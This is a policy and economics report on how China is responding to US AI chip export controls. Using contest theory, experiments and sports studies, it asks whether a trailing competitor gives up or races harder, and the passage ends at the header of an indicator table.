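# Giving up or racing harder: how to read China's response to US AI chip export controls

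## What is China responding to, and why does the direction of its response matter?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who wants to sell a chip above a certain performance to a Chinese buyer needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, and for most of the period the department's policy was to refuse. Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by some months. Observers disagree about how a competitor responds to being behind and short of chips. Some expect Chinese firms and officials to put in less effort because winning looks out of reach, while others expect them to hurry. Much of what China has done since 2022 fits both accounts.

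### Compute and where Chinese firms get it

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and they need chips again after release to answer users' requests. Researchers call this chip capacity compute, and often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes most of the past gains in AI capability to greater use of compute. It adds that the experiments needed to find more efficient methods also use compute, which makes a shortage hard to escape.

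Anthropic wants tighter controls, so its view needs checking against the views of people who do not. Brookings' commentary *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that the controls have lost American firms the Chinese market for little gain, but it too attributes the lag of Chinese models to a lack of compute. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a US Senate committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named chips as the main limit on their ambitions (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*).

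ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute, which is uncertain. One writer for the newsletter added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague worked from the workload of Chinese AI systems and got 2.8 million. The second writer already knew the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between them counts for less, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

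Chinese firms get this compute by importing chips, renting chips abroad and buying chips made in China. Imports mattered most for a long time. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, an analyst told the Straits Times (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). Smugglers bring in additional chips. Feith cites an estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's total compute.

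Renting, or remote access, means that a Chinese firm uses chips in a foreign data centre over a network, so the hardware never enters China. This was legal for years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity this way fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau could have attached conditions to the chips when they left for foreign data centres, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it had not used that power.

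Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Before the latest rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented capacity would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If one million is 30%, the total is a little over three million, which is roughly consistent with ChinaTalk's figures. Brookings had judged in June 2026 that the scale of remote access seemed marginal, but gave no number. The 30% share probably understates the importance of overseas compute, because the Carnegie Endowment concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They apparently preferred that region to data centres in the United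 States, which American agencies can monitor more easily.

China's domestic chips come mainly from Huawei, a telecommunications company that relies on SMIC to manufacture them. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on a range of technical measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Making enough chips is the harder problem. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. An equity analyst told Kok and colleagues in November 2026 that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

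### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first of the broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, they barred exports to China of any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, or better. In October 2023 the bureau issued a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which closed technical gaps and made legal workarounds harder. By 2024 Nvidia was selling a weaker chip in China, the H20, which it had designed to stay within the limits. Brookings estimates that Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of H20s there that year, worth $12 billion to $15 billion.

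The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules on 2 December 2024, according to its *Public Briefing on Changes to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). One of them, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect the same day and extended the United States' claim of authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it. Feith argues that this accidentally opened a gap through which Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced line, until the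 bureau stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

US policy on the H20 changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Commerce Department blocked sales of the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant licences for those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

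The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026. For chips up to roughly the H200's level, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their own orders, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that the Chinese recipient would screen whoever used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips first. As of mid-May 2026, the US government had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Nvidia had sold them no H200s because the Chinese government objected. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China.

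The newest rule deals with remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed it on 16 November 2026, and it came into force on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. (The US government now writes "super intelligence" where others write AI.) The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two separate licence requirements.

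One licence requirement depends on who will use the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of computing speed. The January rule opened case-by-case review to chips rated below 21,000 on that scale, so about 570 chips near the top of that range would reach the threshold. That is a tiny amount of compute compared with the million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent abroad. An operator can't easily stay under the threshold by splitting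 the work between sites, because the bureau adds together data centres that share their workloads.

The other requirement is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already served Chinese firms on a significant scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The requirement on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users, so it doesn't affect some of the ordinary business of shopping and social media companies.

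The controls tightened unevenly, so a Chinese firm planning its purchases in 2025 had to predict American policy as well as cope with it. A firm that avoided Nvidia chips may have done so more because it distrusted future supply than because chips were scarce at the time. For almost the whole period, the largest firms could also rent the chips they could not import, so their conduct before November 2026 is evidence about their response to a partial restriction. The tighter version is less than three weeks old, and although Tencent and Alibaba have already warned of disruption, they have had little time to change course.

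### Whose response?

"China" covers several actors, and the same rule affects each differently. The central government sets industrial policy and can approve or block imports. Brookings suggests that officials accept somewhat weaker models today to build a strong chip industry later. For Huawei, SMIC and the other chipmakers, a ban on Nvidia's products removes their strongest competitor from the home market, while the controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder for them to produce chips.

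Large platform firms such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu run cloud services and consumer apps as well as developing models. They would like more Nvidia chips, and they have an extra reason to dislike depending on Huawei, which competes with several of them in cloud computing. But they have their own money and data centres, while start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI have fewer reserves. The equity analyst in Kok and colleagues' article considered Moonshot and MiniMax the most exposed to the November rule, because they would have to rent capacity from their rivals. A start-up could easily cut back in the same month that the government expanded its chip programme, and neither act alone would show how "China" had responded.

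### Four responses that can look alike

Suppose a Chinese developer used to train a new large model every year and now takes two years. If its managers cut the budget because they decided that they could not catch the American leaders, or that catching them would not be profitable, this is discouragement, meaning that a trailing competitor chooses to put in less effort because its chance of winning or of profiting has fallen. If the managers are still willing to train a model every year and have the money for it but cannot get the chips, the cause is a supply constraint.

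The managers might instead have moved the engineers to designing a chip or building applications on top of existing models. That is redirection, in which effort shifts from one aim to another and the total may stay the same or even grow. Escalation means that the firm puts in more effort because it has fallen behind or lost access to chips, perhaps by doubling its research budget. An escalating firm can also be slow to release its next model if the extra money buys few extra chips, so the pace of releases alone is weak evidence of motive.

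The differences matter for policy because they could lead to different outcomes. A discouraged developer may stay away even when chips become available again, but one that only lacks chips will come back as soon as a new factory opens or a loophole appears. If China redirects its effort into chipmaking, it could be a weaker rival for several years and a more independent one afterwards. If it responds by escalating, each further restriction provokes some of the effort it was meant to limit.

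### What the leader could do with a lead

Many of the people interested in this question worry about the safety of very capable AI. Anthropic argues in its paper that when Chinese developers are close behind, firms in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. The company wants tighter controls to help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and expects safety talks with China to go best from that position. In 2024, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that the leader could "cash in" part of such an advantage by spending time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes it.

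How much of its lead a country loses by pausing to work on safety depends on how fast the competitor behind it is moving. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead, measured at the competitor's old pace, and pauses for six months. If the competitor has kept that pace, the lead shrinks to 12 months. If the competitor has slowed to half speed, the lead shrinks only to 15 months, and if it has doubled its speed, the lead shrinks to six. A government that expected its competitor to double its speed might well not pause at all.

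Anthropic expects a shortage of chips to hold Chinese developers back, and its case relies much more on that shortage than on discouragement. Its paper describes the developers as talented and the Chinese government as strongly motivated, and does not predict that the developers will lose heart. Anthropic also sees little evidence that the controls will speed up China's own chip industry enough to threaten the American lead. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, and the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

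Rendall and colleagues disagree. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel compelled to race if the idea of a contest takes hold. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), count trying to slow a competitor among the priorities of a country that races, and argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival races too. Faster development then reduces safety because, if it goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

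This argument is about racing in general, and chip controls are only one part of it. Neither paper measures how Chinese firms or officials reacted to losing access to chips. Rendall and colleagues even treat the loosening of the H200 rules as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently. They also object that, even if China did ease off, a lead would help safety only if the leader used it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration intends to.

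## When does theory say a trailing competitor gives up, and when does it push harder?

Anthropic and Rendall and colleagues disagree partly about whether falling behind gives a competitor more or less reason to try. Economists study this question with contest theory, which covers any competition whose entrants spend money or effort whether or not they win. Lawsuits, lobbying and patent races are standard examples. Chip controls fit the theory fairly easily because they make compute more expensive for one side but not the other.

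### The lottery contest

The most common model treats effort as lottery tickets. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, trace it to the economist Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980 with court trials and other two-party conflicts in mind. Suppose the leader buys x₁ units of compute and the laggard buys x₂. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If the laggard values winning at V₂ and pays c₂ per unit, its expected gain is

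V₂ × x₂/(x₁ + x₂) − c₂ × x₂

The laggard goes on buying until the last unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings, which happens where

V₂ × x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Now write a₂ for c₂/V₂, the price of a unit as a fraction of the prize. The laggard's condition becomes x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = a₂. By the same reasoning the leader's is x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = a₁. Adding the two conditions gives total compute, and putting that total back into the leader's condition gives the laggard's compute:

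x₁ + x₂ = 1/(a₁ + a₂)

x₂ = a₁/(a₁ + a₂)²

*Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) gives the same formulas in slightly different notation. The laggard's chance of winning is a₁/(a₁ + a₂), so it falls as the laggard's price, a₂, rises.

Suppose both sides value winning at 100, and the leader pays 1 per unit while the laggard pays 2. An export control then doubles the laggard's price to 4.

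| Laggard's price and value | Laggard's compute | Laggard's outlay | Leader's compute | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 2, value 100 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33% |
| Price 4, value 100 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 20% |
| Price 4, value 150 | 7.4 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 27% |

In the second row, the laggard cuts its compute by almost two-thirds and its spending by more than a quarter. The cut in spending is the discouragement effect. The laggard could still spend 22.2, but the money now buys a smaller chance of winning, so it keeps some of it.

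A control may also change what winning is worth. If Chinese officials conclude that depending on American chips is dangerous, they will value a self-reliant AI industry more. In the third row, the value the laggard places on winning therefore rises to 150. The laggard spends about a third more than at the start but has a third less compute.

So "effort" can mean two things that move in opposite directions. Outlay, the money a competitor spends, is evidence of how much it wants to win. Effective effort, here the compute it gets, determines its chance of winning. Someone who looked only at compute would think that export controls had worked, while someone who looked only at outlay would think that they had provoked a race. Rising capital expenditure at a Chinese AI firm is therefore weak evidence that the firm is catching up.

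With the price at 4, the laggard spends more money but gets less compute than it did at the start if it values winning at anything between about 123 and 200, not just at 150. It spends the same amount as at the start if that value is about 123, and it gets as much compute only if the value is 200.

Rationing works differently from a higher price. Suppose the price stays at 2, but the laggard can get only 4 units because nobody has more to sell. The leader again buys 16 units, and the laggard's chance of winning is again 20%. But the laggard spends only 8, and another unit would be worth 4 to it, twice the going price. Its spending has fallen further than in the second row, even though it would buy more if it could. Someone who saw only the fall in spending could easily mistake this supply constraint for discouragement.

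How much the laggard buys also depends on what the leader does. In the second row, the leader cuts back from 22.2 units to 16 because a weaker opponent is easier to beat. If the leader had stayed at 22.2, the laggard would have bought only 1.3 units.

### When the largest effort always wins

Luck plays a large part in the lottery contest, but in an all-pay auction the side that puts in more effort wins for certain, and both sides still pay. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction*, analyzed how players behave when each knows what winning is worth to the other. Let v₁ be the most compute the leader could buy without paying more than the prize is worth to it, and let v₂ be the same limit for the laggard. Neither side can settle on a fixed amount. If the leader always bought v₂, the laggard would stay out, and the leader would then want to buy less, which would bring the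 laggard back.

Both sides therefore randomise. The leader picks any amount from zero to v₂ with equal likelihood. The laggard does the same with probability v₂/v₁ and otherwise buys nothing. If the laggard took part more often, the leader would do best by always buying v₂. *Strategy in Contests* (Konrad, 2007) gives the average efforts as v₂/2 for the leader and v₂²/(2v₁) for the laggard.

With the numbers from the table, v₁ is 100 and v₂ starts at 50, so the laggard takes part half the time, spending 25 and using 12.5 units of compute on average. Doubling its price of compute halves v₂ and cuts the probability of taking part to 25%, average spending to 12.5 and average compute to 3.1. If the value it places on winning then rises to 150, the probability recovers to 37.5%, average spending rises to 28.1 and average compute rises to 7.0. The laggard therefore ends up spending more than it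 did at the start but using less compute, as it did in the lottery, so that result doesn't depend on the lottery.

In an all-pay auction with a single prize, the weaker side also gains nothing on average. Only the player who values winning most has a positive expected gain, according to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*. A government that wants an AI industry for security reasons might tolerate an expected gain of zero for longer than a start-up's investors would.

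### Chances to catch up

A race with several stages can discourage a trailing competitor even if it is as able as the leader. Suppose two sides play a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100. They pay 1 per unit of effort, and each side's chance of winning a round is its share of the total effort in that round. If each has won a round, the deciding round is worth 100 to both. Each buys 25 units and expects to gain 25, which is half the prize minus the cost of its effort.

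In the second round, one side is ahead. The leader gets 100 if it wins the round and a decider worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because winning the round only gets it into the decider. The laggard therefore puts in 4.7 units of effort and the leader 14.1, whereas each put in 16.4 in the first round. A competitor that loses the first round thus cuts its effort by more than two-thirds, but raises it to 25 if it wins the second round anyway. So a firm that slackens for a year in a long race has not necessarily given up.

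Discouragement can be much stronger than this. Drugov and Ryvkin cite earlier work in which every round is an all-pay auction and winning a single round earns nothing. In that version, the trailing player gives up completely as soon as it falls behind. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that discouragement persists even in a very long race. It analyses a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a certain number of rounds ahead. As the lead grows, the leader's chance of winning each further round approaches certainty, even if it is still many rounds from winning the contest.

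Deng and colleagues attribute this to the contest's long memory. Only the total number of wins counts, so an early win helps the leader for the rest of the contest. Players keep trying in contests with a shorter memory, such as one where a competitor must win several rounds in a row or one that may randomly reset. This requires that the leader still wants to finish and that the laggard always has a decent chance of overturning the lead.

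Past investment in AI development seems to carry over only partly. A new training method can make older expertise less useful, but data centres and chip factories remain useful from one generation of models to the next. Export controls target this hardware, so they would probably discourage a laggard more if the race depends mainly on hardware than if it depends mainly on ideas.

What each side knows about the other also affects when the laggard quits. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a chaser that needs two breakthroughs before a deadline and a procrastinating leader that needs only one. The chaser gives up at a certain date if it hasn't had its first breakthrough by then; otherwise it works to the end. It keeps going at least as long when its progress is secret as when it is public, because news of a breakthrough would spur the leader to work. *Fighting for Lemons* (Beccuti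 and Möller, 2020) finds that private information about the prize also encourages players who have fallen behind.

### Rewards for coming second

Whether a reward for the runner-up keeps a laggard in the race depends on how the laggard earns it. A reward that requires no effort makes the laggard try less. In the earlier lottery contest, the laggard's price was 4, its value was 100, and it bought 4 units. If the loser receives 40 for nothing, the laggard has only 60 at stake and, with the leader's stake unchanged, buys 1.7 units.

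Suppose instead that each unit of compute brings the laggard 1 in ordinary business revenue, whoever wins the race. The net price of a unit falls from 4 to 3, and the laggard buys 6.3 units. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, study a similar race, with a prize for each stage as well as for the whole, and find that even a large lead doesn't fully discourage the player who is behind. Much of a Chinese platform firm's return on compute comes from serving customers, so it could fall hopelessly behind in the race for the best model and still have good commercial reasons to buy chips.

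In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms compete for continuing income instead of a single prize. Each firm's income rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but pushing the technology further risks a disaster that ends all income for both. Fudenberg and Koh assume that having a more advanced rival never lowers the proportional gain in income a firm gets from improving its own technology, so a rival's progress gives the firm no reason to stop. The two firms are equally capable, so the model can't show how one with worse access to chips would behave.

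### A leader that helps its follower

In a lottery contest, extra effort by the side that is ahead always reduces what the next unit of effort does for the side that is behind. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression, and point out that it comes from the formula for the winner's chances and has little to do with contests in general. They propose an alternative in which one player's probability of winning, with efforts x and y, is

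½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

The leader's effort makes the laggard's less effective when the parameter *a* is positive, as in the lottery contest, and more effective when *a* is negative, an effect called empowerment.

Their main example is research under different patent regimes. When patents are strong, further research by the leading firm closes off areas of research to the trailing firm. When protection is weak, the results leak out through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, so the trailing firm gets more from its own research. AI looks mixed in this respect. Chinese developers can read American papers and study American models, which suggests empowerment, but they don't benefit from American data centres they can't rent. Chip controls leave most of their access to papers and models in place.

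Spillovers don't necessarily make the race fiercer overall. In the version with full information, total effort rises with suppression up to a moderate level, then falls. That version gives both players the same costs and has no sequence of moves, so it can't show how a laggard responds to a growing handicap.

### A laggard that fears the leader's victory

So far, the loser has lost at most the money it spent. Suppose that losing also does the laggard harm worth 50, because the winner could then dictate terms. Quitting doesn't avoid this harm, since a side that quits also loses. The laggard now has 150 at stake, 100 to win and 50 to avoid losing, so it behaves exactly as in the third row of the table.

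Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include this kind of fear in a model of two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races has a better chance of beating one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, which would harm both. The paper calls the trailing state "desperate" when both states are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither is very afraid of losing control of it.

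Their formulas show this in a case where the loser gets nothing, uncertainty is low, and the laggard would win 12% of the time if both sides paused. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance to 38%. It will race unless it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the two states were level, that threshold would be only 1.6. A larger lead therefore makes the laggard less willing to pause and the leader more willing. If the loser received 30% of the value of winning, the laggard's threshold would drop from 3.6 to 2.2.

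This appears to contradict the lottery contest, where a larger gap reduces the laggard's effort. The results differ because racing in the model of Roussel and colleagues adds risk but requires no spending. The laggard has no budget to cut, so the discouragement effect can't occur. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about safety than about spending, and a laggard could easily cut both its research budget and its safety testing. The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

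### Evidence from laboratories and sport

Theorists disagree about how common discouragement is. Drugov and Ryvkin are sceptical of the usual claim that total effort falls when contestants are unequal, with the weaker side easing off and the stronger side following. Among the commonly used models of a one-off contest, they found only one, apart from equivalent versions, that fits this account exactly. They also constructed a simple contest in which total effort rises as the players become less equal. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, is more favourable to the traditional view and finds that discouragement holds across a large family of contests.

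Drugov and Ryvkin's criticism undermines the worked example less than it might seem to. They show that in models like this one, the effect of rising inequality depends on how it rises. An export control weakens one side without strengthening the other. In the example, this reduces total compute from 33.3 to 20 if values stay the same. Part of that drop is the expected effect of a higher price.

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the lottery contest on 192 students in Munich. The students played 30 rounds in randomly matched pairs, spending points on tickets for a prize of 200 or 1,000 points. In half the sessions everyone got one ticket per point, and in the others one member of each pair got two. The theory predicts that both members of an unequal pair spend about 11% less than players in equal pairs. The weaker players spent 10.4% less when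 the prize was low and 26.5% less when it was high, but the stronger players spent about the same as players in equal pairs.

So only the weaker players were discouraged, and more so when the prize was larger. The low-prize result is fragile because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for the players' characteristics. March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win and hate the thought of losing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which both sides eased off once one had a fourfold advantage. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) reports that, in all-pay auction experiments, rules favouring the weaker side significantly reduced that side's discouragement.

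Professional darts shows a similar pattern among experienced players competing for real money. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 matches between 2010 and 2020, using the random part of the draw to separate the opponent's effect from the player's own ability. Darts players can't obstruct each other, so a worse score against a stronger opponent reflects the player's own response. Weaker players did worse as the skill gap grew, even when it was moderate, while stronger players did slightly better. Throwing first, which is an advantage in darts, improved the weaker player's performance without hurting the stronger player's.

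The best-known field study, by Jennifer Brown, compared professional golf tournaments that Tiger Woods entered, at a time when he dominated the sport, with tournaments he missed. Higher-skill players scored 0.8 strokes worse on average when Woods took part, according to her abstract, which is reproduced in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. The effect grew during his winning streaks and vanished during his slumps, and Brown found no sign that his rivals had taken more risks. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) quotes her estimate that Woods would have earned $48.4 million from 1999 to 2006, instead of $54.5 million, if his rivals had played as usual.

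A four-round tournament takes roughly 280 strokes, so 0.8 strokes is about 0.3%. That was enough to move a good deal of prize money, but it is too small to count as giving up. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* notes that the effect was strongest among the top-ranked players, who competed with Woods directly for the largest prizes. Lower-skill players, who had little chance of winning anyway, played no differently.

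Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list a study of chess that also found a negative effect of superstars, but studies of sprinting, track and field, and swimming found that athletes did better alongside strong competitors. Part of the reason may be that a runner can see a rival in the next lane, while a golfer often can't. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) concludes from Brown's work that competition may well help when rivals are closely matched, while a large difference in skill reduces effort.

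On balance, the evidence supports a modest discouragement effect on the weaker side and little or none on the stronger. In the worked example, the leader would therefore probably relax less than the formulas suggest. If the leader kept buying 22.2 units, a laggard that faced a price of 4 and valued winning at 150 would buy 6.6 units for 26.6, still spending more money and getting less compute than at the start. But all these studies are of individuals competing for minutes or days for a known prize, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how far a Chinese firm would cut its budget.

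### Where a state differs from a contestant

The models assume that one decision-maker bears all the costs and collects all the benefits. In China, officials, developers and chipmakers share them, so the value of winning might rise for the state but stay the same or fall for a start-up. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, because the people and organisations within a country play strategic games of their own.

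Subsidies can also hide a rise in national spending from a firm's accounts. Suppose the state pays half the laggard's price of 4. The firm still pays 2 per unit, so it buys 11.1 units and spends 22.2 of its own money. Its accounts look the same as before the control, but the country now spends 44.4, twice as much.

These models also assume that a contestant can't change its price, whereas a state can spend money to lower it. In the lottery contest, a player's expected gain equals the value it places on winning times the square of its chance of winning. For the laggard, that is 11.1 at a price of 2 and 4 at a price of 4, so it would pay up to 7.1 to get its old price back. If it valued winning at 150, it would pay up to 16.4. Building chip factories is an attempt to lower the price. It counts as redirection, and the benefit arrives years after the cost. None of the one-off contests above includes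 this kind of investment.

In this case, the US government also sets the terms on which Chinese firms can buy US chips, and it can change them, as it did twice for the H20 in 2025. A Chinese firm that expects tighter controls might buy chips early and then stop, which would look like racing harder and then giving up. If it thinks visible success would lead Washington to tighten controls, it has a reason to keep quiet about its progress.

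Unlike a sports contest, which has a known end time and prize, AI has no agreed definition of what would count as winning, or when. This matters because the pattern of stopping in Chen and Liu's model depends on a fixed deadline. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, both firms may keep racing until a disaster occurs if each is slow to notice that the other has stopped.

Most of the simpler models also assume that each side knows how much the other values winning. To predict whether a control would lead to the second or third row of the table, an American official would need to know how much Beijing values winning. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe that directly, and Beijing may have reasons to misrepresent it, so the official would have to infer it from what China does.

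## Which behaviours would distinguish giving up from racing harder?

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100 units of compute a year and can get them, until a new export control limits it to 40. Its managers may be discouraged and now want only 60, they may still want 100, or they may be so alarmed by the restriction that they want 150. The developer uses 40 units in all three cases, so counting its chips doesn't show how much compute its managers want.

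Economists call this an identification problem because several causes would produce the same data, so no one can tell from the data which one was at work. A firm's actions depend on both its willingness and its ability, and export controls affect both. They directly reduce ability, and may raise or lower willingness. In the example, the observer sees only the smaller of the two amounts.

A firm's ability to race depends on money as well as chips. ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that the AI labs of 13 listed Chinese companies earn less than 8% of what those companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the estimate, expects financing to be the more decisive constraint in the long run. A firm that couldn't raise money would look as if it were giving up even if it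 could buy chips freely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips and had never been money, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Wright and Liang could both be right, since they were discussing different firms at different times.

There can also be more than one cause. A developer that wants 60 units but can get only 40 is both discouraged and short of chips. If supply returned, it would increase its purchases to 60 units and then stop.

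### Signs that fit several responses

Falling spending is the most obvious example. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), also says that Chinese chipmakers can't meet the demand, and that three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. A company that puts the money into its own chip unit is redirecting it, while one that orders Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's is only changing supplier. Total spending could fall because there aren't enough chips to buy, because managers think the race is lost, or because the companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington will enforce the new rule.

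Delayed model releases are also hard to interpret, because a discouraged lab would be late and so would one attempting something much larger than before. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives two causes for the delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI): the November rule on remote access, and OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The rule had been in force for a week when the article appeared, so it probably doesn't explain much of the delay to a model that takes months to build.

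Many Chinese developers release their models openly for anyone to download and run. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats compute-efficient Chinese models as an adjustment to American restrictions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes open release as a way to win users worldwide and then sell them support. Open release also helps a developer short of chips, because users run the model on their own hardware. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in 2025, presumably because it lacked the compute to meet demand. A firm that no longer expects to sell the best model also loses less by giving a good one away.

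A turn to applications could be redirection or ordinary business. Brookings attributes China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robotics partly to necessity, since Chinese firms have fewer chips and less money than American ones, and partly to Beijing's policies. Beijing might have adopted the same policies without any controls.

A new chip subsidy could mean that the government wants to race harder or that it is replacing imports it can no longer get. The government could also have given up on the current generation of AI models and be preparing for a later one. The subsidy may not be a response to the controls if officials had already planned it.

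Rising activity can also be a misleading sign of racing harder. According to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), Beijing appears to want data centres to absorb surplus renewable power. A new data centre next to a wind farm may therefore reflect energy policy as much as any race with the United States.

### Ten indicators

Intelligence analysts often face this kind of problem. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), drawn from articles for CIA analysts, calls evidence diagnostic if it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time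 and asks how well it fits each explanation, instead of picking a favourite and collecting support for it. According to Dhami and colleagues (2019), American intelligence agencies adopted techniques like this after failures such as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The table below applies the method to a Chinese AI developer that has lost access to some of its chips.

| Behaviour | Discouragement | Escalation | Supply constraint | Redirection |
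|---|---|---|---|---|
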